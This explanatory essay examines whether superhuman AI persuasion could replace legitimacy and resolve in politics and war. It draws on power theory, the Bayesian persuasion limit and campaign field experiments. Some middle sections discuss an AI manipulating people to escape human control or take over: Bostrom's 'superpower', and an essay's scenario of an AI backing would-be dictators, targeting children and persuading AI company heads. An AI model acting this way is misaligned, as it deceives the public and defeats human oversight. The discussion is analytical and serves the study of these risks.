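# Superhuman AI persuasion as a substitute for legitimacy and resolve

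## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Governments and armies often fail to get what they want even when they have far greater resources than their opponents. France and then the United States lost wars in Vietnam to a much poorer enemy, and rulers with large police forces have fallen to crowds who no longer accepted their right to rule. These outcomes also depended on what people believed and would put up with. Superhuman AI persuasion is the proposed ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions better than the best human persuaders can. Some writers expect that a powerful actor with this ability could avoid such failures by persuading a population to accept its rule or an enemy not to fight.

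### Resources and results

The political scientist David Baldwin named the general problem "the paradox of unrealized power" in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). One explanation is that the stronger party had the resources it needed but used them badly, through incompetence, bad luck or a lack of nerve. Baldwin preferred another, that its resources were suited to a different task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack but do nothing to win over the people of a distant country. Some assets even become liabilities. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

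A statement about power is therefore incomplete until it specifies whom the power affects (its domain) and in what matter (its scope). Money is nearly an exception in economic life, since its owner can exchange it for almost any other good. Baldwin argued that no political resource is nearly as easy to convert, although information is easier to convert than most.

If an AI system shifts undecided voters' views on a tax, that shows it can persuade those voters about that tax, but not that it could shift a general's loyalty. Anyone who treats persuasive skill as a substitute for legitimacy and resolve is in effect assuming that it works on any audience and any issue.

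### Legitimacy and resolve

In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, legitimacy is people's acceptance that a ruler or institution is entitled to their obedience. Philosophers also use a normative sense, in which a government is legitimate only if its rule is justified, whatever its subjects think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) covers both senses and Weber's reason for caring about the first, which is that an order people believe in is more stable than one that rests on self-interest or habit. A ruler whose subjects lack that belief has a legitimacy deficit, and must make up for it with force, payment or persuasion.

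The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's account leaves out people's standards. He held that a government is legitimate when people can justify it by what they already believe about who may rule. A persuader could therefore try to change what people believe about the ruler, such as whether he won the election honestly, or the standard itself, such as whether winning elections is what gives anyone the right to rule. The standard is probably much harder to change, since people learn such standards early and share them with everyone around them.

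Resolve is willingness to keep making sacrifices for a goal, and an actor has a resolve deficit when it is less willing than its opponent to make the sacrifices a contest requires. Nobody can observe resolve directly, and inferring it from the result (they gave up, so they must have cared less) explains nothing. In *Resolve in international politics*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2019) instead used experiments on Americans' support for military interventions and an analysis of interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003. He found that resolve was an interaction between the situation, including the losses from fighting and from backing down, and the dispositions people bring to it. Dispositions mattered especially, and they were the same traits psychologists use to explain ordinary willpower. Kertzer's earlier paper, *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017), had pointed to two of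 them: how people weigh the future against the present, and how they feel about risk. A message can plausibly change what people think is at stake, but it is less obvious how it would make them more patient.

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Andrew Mack, 1975) examines how a strong state comes to have a resolve deficit. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there, but it lost the war. The decisive defeat, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only about 3 per cent of the French forces in Indochina, but it ended the French government's political ability to continue the war.

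Mack starts from the fact that the insurgents could not invade France. The war was total for the insurgents, because a foreign army occupied their country, but limited for France, which would survive whatever happened. A limited war has to compete with other uses of money and men, and as casualties and taxes rise without a victory, the people who bear them begin to ask why. In Algeria the French won the Battle of Algiers outright and kept the military initiative, but gave up within four years. The United States also fought a limited war in Vietnam. At the peak of the ground war it had about a quarter of one per cent of its population there, and domestic politics stopped it from sending more.

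Mack's account leaves room for a persuader. Mack wrote that it hardly matters whether a government's claims about the national interest are true; what counts is what the war's opponents believe is at stake and how much political weight they can muster. But Mack also traced French opposition mainly to the burden the war placed on the French themselves. A persuader would have to keep winning the argument as that burden grew.

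One reply to Mack is that only democracies have this problem. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968 without facing protest at home. Mack answered with Portugal, whose dictatorship suppressed open opposition to its wars in Africa while members of the ruling elite still disagreed about whether the wars were worth fighting. The regime's control over what the public heard did not prevent officers from overthrowing it in 1974, after Mack had finished the main text. The new government dropped the demand that the African territories remain part of Portugal.

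Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, applied the same history to AI in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He pointed out that the United States lost to both Vietnam and the Taliban despite its unquestioned technological dominance. Between nuclear powers, the balance of resources matters even less, because the advantage goes to the side willing to run the greater risk.

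### Who expects AI to change this

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Fox News noted at the time that he did not say what they might be. Two years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argued that he had been right. By then Altman was describing a different form of the worry. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he spoke of a model that talks to the whole world and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said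 he hoped Cowen was right.

Elon Musk went further in October 2026, writing that many people would "get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. "One-shotted" is video-game slang for being defeated by a single blow. According to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026), Musk neither defined the term nor gave an example.

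None of these remarks is about winning a war or staying in power, and unintended influence is of no use to a ruler who wants a particular result. The clearest source for the political claim is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published in January 2026. The essay is a warning, and it covers two of the four forms that the claim can take.

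The first form concerns consent among the ruled. Amodei imagines a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. He argues that such systems could probably brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology, and that a leader could use them to secure loyalty under repression that would normally cause a revolt. He also describes AI surveillance and armies of autonomous drones, but these would let a ruler do without consent rather than produce it, so a regime that survived by using them would not be evidence for the power of persuasion.

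Mack's argument suggests a second form, in which a government uses AI to sustain its own public's will to continue a costly war. In a third form, AI is used to split an opposition by convincing members of a rebel alliance or hostile coalition that their partners are about to desert them or that a separate deal would suit them better. This is divide-and-rule, which means weakening opponents by preventing or breaking cooperation among them.

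The last form is breaking an adversary's will. Amodei raises the possibility of influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons, and of taking over countries with surveillance and propaganda alone, so gradually that a nuclear response would never seem appropriate.

Some of these claims could easily be true and others false. A government addressing its own citizens may start with some trust and with control of the schools and the news, while an enemy addressing them has neither advantage.

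### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and payment

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. Force, threats, bribes and persuasion can all do this. Persuasion means changing beliefs, attitudes or actions by communication, without force or payment. If soldiers surrender after reading a leaflet that threatens them with bombing, they do so mostly because of the bombers. If they surrender after reading one that offers them cash, they do so because of the cash. Even if an AI wrote either leaflet very well, the surrender would be little evidence of its power to persuade.

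Manipulation is harder to define. A workable definition is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, reviews the rival accounts and finds problems with each. A definition that requires deceit excludes nagging and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulation. One that requires bad reasons presented as good ones misses tactics that give no reasons. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter on the same debate, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

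Philosophers often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and sound argument. Persuasion in the broader sense used above includes manipulative talk, and being willing to lie gives a persuader more options. Manipulation also matters for the first form of the claim because, as Noggle notes, it appears to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. A ruler who manipulated a whole population into acceptance would have legitimacy in Weber's sense but, on most normative accounts, would lack the right to rule.

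Noggle also distinguishes influencing a person's state of mind from changing the person's situation, and puts dividing an opposing coalition in the second group. A government that offers one rebel faction a ministry changes that faction's options, which requires no eloquence. So when a coalition breaks up, the first question is whether someone persuaded its members to split or made one of them a better offer.

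### What "superhuman" means, and how to measure it

People use "superhuman" in at least three senses: an AI might persuade better than the average person, better than the best human experts, or so well that practically nobody could resist it. The second sense is the useful one, provided the AI and the experts are compared under the same conditions. Recent experiments support the claim that AI is superhuman in this sense in text conversations. Karthik Tadepalli accepts these results in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) but denies that the advantage has carried over to politics. Musk's remark, taken literally, needs the third sense. Persuading better than experts does not show that an AI is practically irresistible, just as a chess engine that beats every grandmaster still cannot win from a hopeless position. Whether persuasive skill has a similar limit is disputed.

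Researchers usually report effects in one of two units. The first is the change in the percentage of people who hold a view. If 400 out of 1,000 people support a new tax, and 450 do after reading a message, support has risen by 5 percentage points, from 40 to 45 per cent. The second unit is points on a rating scale. Many experiments ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and report how far the average moves. A 5-point shift on such a scale could mean that everybody moved by 5 points, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest stayed where they were, so it does not mean that 5 per cent of people changed sides.

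The other unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Researchers use it to compare studies that use different scales. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and a message moves the average by 4, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the original group to above about 58 per cent of it.

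A comparison between two persuaders measures only the difference between their effects. If an AI moves people 5 points further than an expert does, the AI might have moved them 6 points and the expert 1, or the AI 25 and the expert 20.

### What each form of the claim has to show

An average shift in an experiment measures only one of the steps needed for persuasion to change what people do. The intended audience must first receive the message and attend to it, which researchers call exposure. The message must then change their views, and the change must last until it matters (its durability). People must also act on their new views, sometimes at real risk to themselves. Throughout, rival messages, events and irritation at the attempt to persuade them must not reverse the change.

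| Aim | Who must receive the message | What must change, and last | What they must then do | What may move them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent among the ruled | Most of the population, including the discontented | Belief that the ruler is entitled to obedience | Obey without force or payment, for years | Daily experience of the regime, friends and family, dissidents |
| One's own public's will | Voters, conscripts and the political elite | Belief that the war is worth its cost | Keep paying, serving and voting for it | Casualties, taxes, an anti-war movement |
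| A split opposition | Leaders and members of the allied groups | Trust in partners, or the value placed on the alliance | Leave, or stop cooperating | Partners who talk to one another, a shared enemy |
| An adversary's will | Enemy civilians, soldiers or commanders | Willingness to bear further costs | Surrender, desert or press for peace | Their own government, anger at the attacker, fear of occupation |

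The success rates at each step multiply, so a high rate at one step does not guarantee a large overall effect. Suppose that a campaign aims at ten million people, that a fifth of them read the message, and that 5 per cent of those readers change their minds. If half of the converts still hold the new view a month later, and half of those act on it, the campaign has changed the behaviour of 25,000 people. That could swing a close election, but it is far short of the general acceptance that an unpopular ruler needs. The same rates applied to 200 senior officers would produce less than one defector, although a persuader with only 200 targets could spend far more effort on each of them and might need to win over only a few.

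## Theoretical arguments for and against very strong persuasion

Nobody can yet test a persuader far more intelligent than any human, so the debate about how strong persuasion could become rests largely on theory.

### Intelligence and the search for what works

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world, along with strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people's decisions. Bostrom counted the ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. He thought an AI might reach that level because a system that was very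 good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked.

This assumes that there is much more social skill to acquire, and that acquiring it brings power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their dominance over other animals, and Davis answered that a much larger earlier increase had not had that effect. A supercomputer might be smarter than us without controlling us, just as elephants are smarter than mice but don't control them. One reply is that the last increase mattered because it let people store knowledge and pass it on, and an AI trained on human writing starts with that advantage.

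An AI that could simulate a particular person accurately could try thousands of arguments on the simulation and use only the one that worked best. A reader commenting on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that persuasion would then become an optimisation problem. Another reader objected that persuasion involves much more than choosing words. The same sentence works differently when a large, frightening man says it than when a small child or an AI does, and the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games. But this reader admitted to having no real argument against simulating someone and seeing what works.

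No simulation of a person would be perfect, and a search through thousands of messages tends to pick out those whose effects the simulation gets wrong. Trials on real people would correct such errors. A shop selling shoes can easily test each message on thousands of customers, but a general decides whether to mutiny perhaps once in a career, so trial and error would teach a persuader very little about generals.

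A persuader could also exploit inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where he started, but poorer. Economists call this a money pump. Most people are inconsistent in less tidy ways. A town council might reject a "surrender" but accept a "ceasefire" on identical terms, so a persuader who knew which description the members responded to could change their decision without changing any fact. But unless the decision was irreversible, an opponent could change it back by calling the terms a surrender again.

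### Dictators and their proxies

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need exotic methods. Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte were human, and each came to control a large country, so a superintelligence could do at least as much. It would choose an ambitious person, or more realistically a portfolio of them, and help them take over.

The obvious objection is that these men were lucky in their times, and that many others with the same ambitions got nowhere. The essay accepts that most fail, but an AI could back many candidates and give more help to those who made progress. It could also wait for a crisis, as Lenin did through years of failure until a war gave him his opportunity, and AI may itself cause one by putting people out of work. The essay also argues that success is not pure luck, because people who pursue power as deliberately as Lenin and Hitler, who both wrote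 about their plans years beforehand, are much more common among dictators than in the general population.

That last point shows that ambition helps people gain power, but not how much persuasion contributed. Lenin and Bonaparte both took power with the help of armed men, and all three rulers kept it partly by force. Their careers give a lower bound on what someone can achieve by every available means in a country already in trouble. A separate problem with the portfolio is that would-be dictators of the same country are rivals.

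The essay also concedes that religions find it hard to convert ordinary adults, and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers. It suggests that an AI could turn to children if adults proved too difficult, and it takes cases of chatbot-related delusion as evidence that some adults are easy to sway. Its most plausible suggestion is that the AI could start with the heads of AI companies, whose products already reach almost a billion people. It would then have to persuade only a handful of people, about whom it could learn a great deal.

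### Skill ceilings and societies that adapt

The essay was a reply to its author's friend, who believed that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient stock market, easy profits disappear because so many people are looking for them. Likewise, if there were an easy way to gain power by talking, ambitious people would already have used it and their rivals would have learned to block it. Societies also react to new methods, because people notice that something odd is going on and begin to resist, whereas a computer with a security flaw works normally until someone breaks in.

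The essay answers that this market fails in bad times. Revolutions are common, and some dictators have held power for life. Adaptation also takes time and depends on people noticing what is happening. A persuader who talked to each person privately would be harder to notice than a propaganda ministry. The outcome also depends on whether rivals would have the same tools. One reader of the essay expected AI to spread power more evenly by letting more people compete for it, and another replied that the owners of very expensive machines could use them to concentrate power.

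A separate argument concerns the skill ceiling, the level beyond which further ability stops improving results. The ceiling is very low in noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw, and high in chess, where a tiny group of players beats everybody else. Activities with high ceilings tend to have clear rules, an objective measure of success and little noise, all of which politics lacks. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and no one has done it repeatedly in different countries. Beyond a fairly modest level of skill, success in sales depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

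The evidence about politicians is weak, because nobody lives long enough to rise to power in ten different countries. The evidence about sales may even count in favour of AI, which can find likely customers and make many attempts very cheaply.

A better reply accepts that mass messages have a low ceiling but denies that individual conversations do. A slogan addressed to millions can use only what they have in common, and a competent campaign soon finds most of the appeals that work. Individuals differ in thousands of ways, and many leave a long record of themselves online. A politician who could spend fifteen minutes alone with every voter could raise just the issues that each voter already thought important. AI could hold similar conversations with a whole population. But people talk to one another, and if the politician had promised lower taxes to one neighbour and higher pensions to the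 next, the neighbours might find out.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, treats their predictions about persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Experiments on people's opinions would not settle the disagreement, because people risk nothing by changing their minds in a survey, whereas a soldier persuaded to desert may be shot.

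### How people vet what they are told

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), thinks that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. He told 80,000 Hours that evolution preserves communication only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, as cave animals lose their sight. In his view, people can safely learn so much from others because they can check what they are told.

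Mercier calls these checks "open vigilance". People first compare a claim with what they already believe. If told there is an elephant in the garden, they will doubt it. They may still accept a claim that conflicts with their beliefs if the speaker gives a convincing argument or if they trust the speaker. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has reason to tell it. Poker players don't believe even a brother who advises them to fold, because he gains if they do. Without either a convincing argument or trust, people keep their old view. Mercier says that people are less willing to change their minds when they are tired or distracted, contrary to the popular idea of brainwashing.

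He also distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which they may hold just as confidently but seldom act on. Someone who sees his boss shredding documents keeps quiet out of fear, whereas a man who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will say so in public without acting as though he expected the CIA to kill him. A persuader who gave millions of people a new reflective belief might therefore change what they said about a ruler without changing what they would risk for him.

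Mercier, who said he did not know much about language models, was not worried about AI. He said attention is already scarce, so another thousand articles on a subject would find no readers. He thought any gain in persuasion would most likely come from personalised arguments, but that it would be hard to get people to spend time on them. An argument made for one person would also be harder to share with friends. He thought widespread fakery would lead people to stop changing their minds at all.

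*Book Review*, the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict's review of Mercier's book, accepts that writers have exaggerated human gullibility but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument leaves room for deception, because listening has to benefit listeners only on average, and it can do so even if skilled liars often succeed.

Mercier's own account of trust suggests a stronger reply. An AI assistant that people consult every day already has their attention. If it has given a minister good advice for a year, he has sound reasons to believe it, and he may still believe it, even without eloquent arguments, when it falsely tells him that his oldest adviser is disloyal. However, such a deception uses up a reputation that took a long time to build, and only someone who controls an assistant the target already relies on can attempt it. Enemies seldom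 have that control.

### Bayesian persuasion

Economists have worked out how far a persuader can sway someone who makes no mistakes in reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a "sender" who chooses what information a "receiver" gets. The receiver knows what the sender wants and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

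In their main example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he decided, and the law requires him to report the full result.

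Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone. After a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. The judge knows that half of the 60 defendants it points to are guilty, which just meets her threshold, so she convicts them all. She does this knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Ignoring his evidence would not help her, because she would still make 30 mistakes by acquitting the guilty defendants.

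He cannot get more than 60, because the judge's belief after the investigation, averaged over all the possible results, must equal her belief before it. If she expected the investigation to make her more confident of guilt on average, she ought to be more confident already. So if one result would raise her belief, another possible result must lower it.

The general limit follows in two steps. Let p be the receiver's prior (her belief before any message), t the threshold at which she does what the sender wants, and q the probability that she ends up at or above t. The cases in which she reaches the threshold contribute at least q × t to her average belief, and the other cases cannot contribute less than zero. Since the average is p,

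q × t ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ p / t.

This holds whenever the prior is below the threshold. For the prosecutor it gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent.

Now suppose the sender is an enemy. A garrison commander thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that his government has secretly decided to abandon the garrison, and he would surrender only if he were at least 80 per cent sure of it. The enemy has at most a 2.5 per cent chance (0.02 / 0.8) of making him that sure. In 1,000 such cases, the government would have decided to abandon the garrison in 20. The enemy could present the same convincing evidence in those 20 cases and in at most 5 others, because 20 out of 25 is 80 per cent. If the government has not decided to abandon the garrison, the enemy's chance of convincing him is therefore at most 5 in 980, or about half of one per cent.

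In this derivation, the limit does not depend on the sender's intelligence, so a superintelligence would face the same limit as an unintelligent propagandist. Sending more messages would not help, because the limit applies to what the officer believes after receiving all of them.

The prosecutor gained only because the judge's decision switched at a threshold. If a citizen's support for a ruler rose in proportion to her belief that he had won the election honestly, no selection of evidence could raise her average support, because none could raise her average belief. A ruler who needs general acceptance may be in this position, but one who needs a few officers to make a yes-or-no choice is in a position closer to the prosecutor's.

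### How deception escapes the limit

The limit assumes that the receiver understands how the sender chose the messages, so it does not apply to successful deception. If the judge wrongly believed that every investigation was perfect, the prosecutor could report guilt each time and get 100 convictions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including games where he may say whatever he likes. Being allowed to lie therefore doesn't by itself let him gain more, because a rational receiver who knows that he may be lying discounts what he says. To gain more, he needs the receiver to be mistaken about where the message came from or how he produced it.

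Evidence can raise the officer's belief in the claim from 2 per cent to 80 only if he thinks it is 196 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A forged order in his commander's handwriting might seem that strong if he thinks such forgeries are almost impossible. If he learns that good forgeries are common, and estimates that one would turn up in a tenth of the cases where the claim is false, the same order raises his belief only to about 17 per cent. AI makes forgery easier, but it can also make people trust documents less, which is the stubbornness Mercier expects.

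The model also holds fixed what the receiver wants, and so leaves out payment and coercion. If the enemy surrounded the garrison and offered safe passage, the officer might be willing to surrender once he thought it 10 per cent likely that his government had abandoned him. The enemy's best chance of getting him to surrender would then rise from 2.5 to 20 per cent, mostly because of the siege. Talk that changed what the officer cared about could also lower his threshold, and the model puts no limit on that effect. The arguments from simulation and inconsistent preferences are most plausible for this kind of talk, because they concern how people differ from the ideal judge.

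### Rival persuaders

A sender who reaches the limit leaves the receiver exactly at her threshold, so a little opposing evidence is enough to change her decision. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) studied senders with directly opposed aims who choose their investigations independently and at the same time. They found that the receiver typically learns the whole truth in every equilibrium (an outcome in which no sender could do better by changing only his own choice).

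Each sender can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than full disclosure would give them. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that either. If any doubt that mattered to them remained, at least one of them could profit by running a test that sometimes gives a nearly conclusive answer. When the defendant has a lawyer who can order her own tests, the prosecutor's convictions fall from 60 to 30. If the officer's government can send him its own evidence, the enemy's chance of success falls from 2.5 to 2 per cent, and the enemy succeeds only when the government has abandoned the garrison.

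Competition does not always work so well. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) gives the example of two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its own drug works or keep quiet. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be effective. If both companies reveal the facts, each sells to 34 per cent of customers. If neither does, each sells to 25 per cent. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival sells to 40. Each company therefore does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If each company could test the other's drug, there would be an equilibrium in which customers learned everything. The general condition for competition to work well is that any one sender can reveal as much as all of them could together.

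*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) showed that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, senders may disclose less because they expect others to disclose it, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye) found in a laboratory test that two rivals, speaking one after the other, together revealed more than one sender alone.

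Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages, and that the receiver can process every message without effort. A government that jails its critics removes rival persuaders, and one that drowns them out with machine-written text violates the first assumption. An enemy addressing the same population from abroad can seldom silence the government, which will respond.

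## Field experiments on political persuasion by humans

Election campaigns provide the best evidence of how well humans persuade large numbers of people, because campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts.

### Where the minimal-effects view came from

In the 1920s, after the growth of mass advertising and wartime propaganda, the journalist Walter Lippmann described citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues later interviewed the same groups of American voters repeatedly throughout presidential campaigns. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) recount in *Persuasion* that months of intensive campaigning made most of these voters surer of their original views. Very few changed party, and those who had seen most of the campaign were, if anything, the least likely to change.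 In 1960 Joseph Klapper concluded from this and similar research that mass communication was "more likely to reinforce the existing opinions of its audience" than to change them. The idea that political messages have "minimal effects" dominated research for decades.

These surveys could not establish cause. People who follow a campaign closely tend to be committed partisans, who would rarely switch parties anyway. Two effective campaigns might also have cancelled each other out. Later reviewers mostly rejected the minimal-effects view, but they too relied largely on studies without random assignment, or on effects measured long before election day.

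A randomised field experiment avoids both problems. If a campaign visits a random half of the voters on a list, the other half show how the visited voters would have behaved without a visit. The opposing campaign cannot hide the effect by replying only to the visited voters, because it does not know who they are.

### The persuasion rate

A simple comparison of the two groups can make a message look weaker than it was, since some people never received it and others already agreed with it. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It estimates what percentage of people changed their behaviour, among those who received the message and were not already doing what it asked:

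persuasion rate = (difference in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already persuaded

Suppose that 42 per cent of people support a party in towns that receive a new television channel, against 40 per cent in towns that do not. Half the people in the first group of towns watch the channel, and nobody in the second group can. Dividing the 2-point difference by 0.5 gives 4 points. Since 40 per cent would have supported the party anyway, only 60 per cent were left to persuade. Dividing 4 by 0.6 gives a persuasion rate of about 6.7 per cent, although the channel raised the party's overall support by only 2 points.

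In the published version of their review, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) calculated the persuasion rate for dozens of campaigns and media outlets. In one campaign, canvassers in New Haven went door to door in 1998 urging people to vote. Turnout was 47.2 per cent in the group they tried to visit and 44.8 per cent in the group they did not try to visit. The canvassers reached only about 28 per cent of the people they tried to visit, so the persuasion rate was 15.6 per cent. The rate for postcards with the same message was about 1 per cent. Both rates are for getting people to vote, which does not require changing anyone's mind about a candidate.

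The persuasion rate depends on the quality of the message and on what the audience already believed, so it is not a fixed property of people or of a medium. Jun and Lee (2023) showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the usual calculation often overstates the true rate.

### Visits, calls and leaflets

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments with nine studies of their own to test whether mail, phone calls, visits and advertisements changed which candidate Americans supported. The earlier experiments suggested that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence was one in 175.

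Few earlier experiments had measured face-to-face conversation precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which canvasses on a large scale. It first recruited voters by post for an online survey about many subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political or a placebo message. Both scripts began identically, which let the researchers compare people who had answered the door in each group. Afterwards these people filled in another survey.

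The political script was partly personalised, in that the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then described the candidates' records on it. Even so, the average effect in the experiments from the last two months of the 2016 campaign was almost exactly zero (-0.005 standard deviations). When Kalla and Broockman pooled all the studies of personal contact near an election, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a plausible range from -0.50 to 1.66.

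The canvassers were good at their job. Before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. Most of that gain seemed to last into the final week of the campaign, though the later estimate was imprecise. The organisation also raised turnout in North Carolina in 2016 by nearly 2 points.

Timing made a great difference in general elections. In the four campaigns below, researchers measured the effect of early contact soon afterward and again near the election. In three, they could also measure the effect of contact close to election day.

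| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon afterwards | Early contact, measured near or after the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative elections | +3.0 points | -0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | +5.4 | -0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | +5.9 | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington State legislative seat | +5.8 | +1.9 | Not measured |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of the Texas advertisements had gone within a week.

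### Why effects shrink near an election

In Kalla and Broockman's account, a message can work by telling voters something new or by drawing their attention to something they already know. Neither is easy close to an election, because the news and the rival campaigns have already covered the main arguments and voters remember what they care to. Party labels make persuasion harder still. Most American voters agree with their own party on the issues they have opinions about, so learning more about the candidates seldom gives them a reason to vote for the other side.

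Party labels don't distinguish the candidates in primaries, who all belong to one party, and they don't appear on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a proposal. Kalla and Broockman found clear persuasive effects in both, although most of these contests were competitive. During a single set of visits in North Carolina, canvassers' conversations about the presidential and Senate candidates had no detectable effect, but the leaflets they left behind about a non-partisan state Supreme Court election raised support by 0.18 standard deviations.

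Here the rival's earlier messages leave a new message with little to add, which is different from two campaigns cancelling each other out. Kalla and Broockman considered whether voters had received too many messages for one more to matter, and replied that the great majority had received no other doorstep visit of this kind. But voters could still have been saturated by television and the news, which is close to Kalla and Broockman's own explanation.

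### Advertisements

An average near zero could conceal large effects on some voters, or a few persuasive messages among many ineffective ones. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such cases in *The small effects of political advertising are small*. In 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed randomly chosen Americans either real campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. They tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

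The advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. The researchers allowed for some variation between advertisements but found no sign of large effects for any combination of message and audience.

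The campaigns' own tests are more precise. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 people. The experiments were run by Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The researchers had every relevant test in Swayable's archive, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that had failed.

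Immediately after watching an advertisement, viewers rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate on a 100-point scale. The average advertisement moved them by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 in elections below the presidential level in 2020, and by 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements were commonly 50 per cent more or less effective than the average, but it was hard to tell in advance which would be better. The researchers looked at tone, anger, testimonials, new facts and many other features that scholars and consultants recommend, and almost none predicted success from one election to the next.

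In simulations of a typical Senate campaign, Hewitt and colleagues found that it should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing advertisements. This supports the theoretical argument that a persuader gains by searching for what works, but testing could find only small improvements among advertisements of this kind. In the presidential race, effects averaged 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Even an advertisement two standard deviations above the average, better than about 97 per cent of the others, would have moved viewers by only about 1.5 points.

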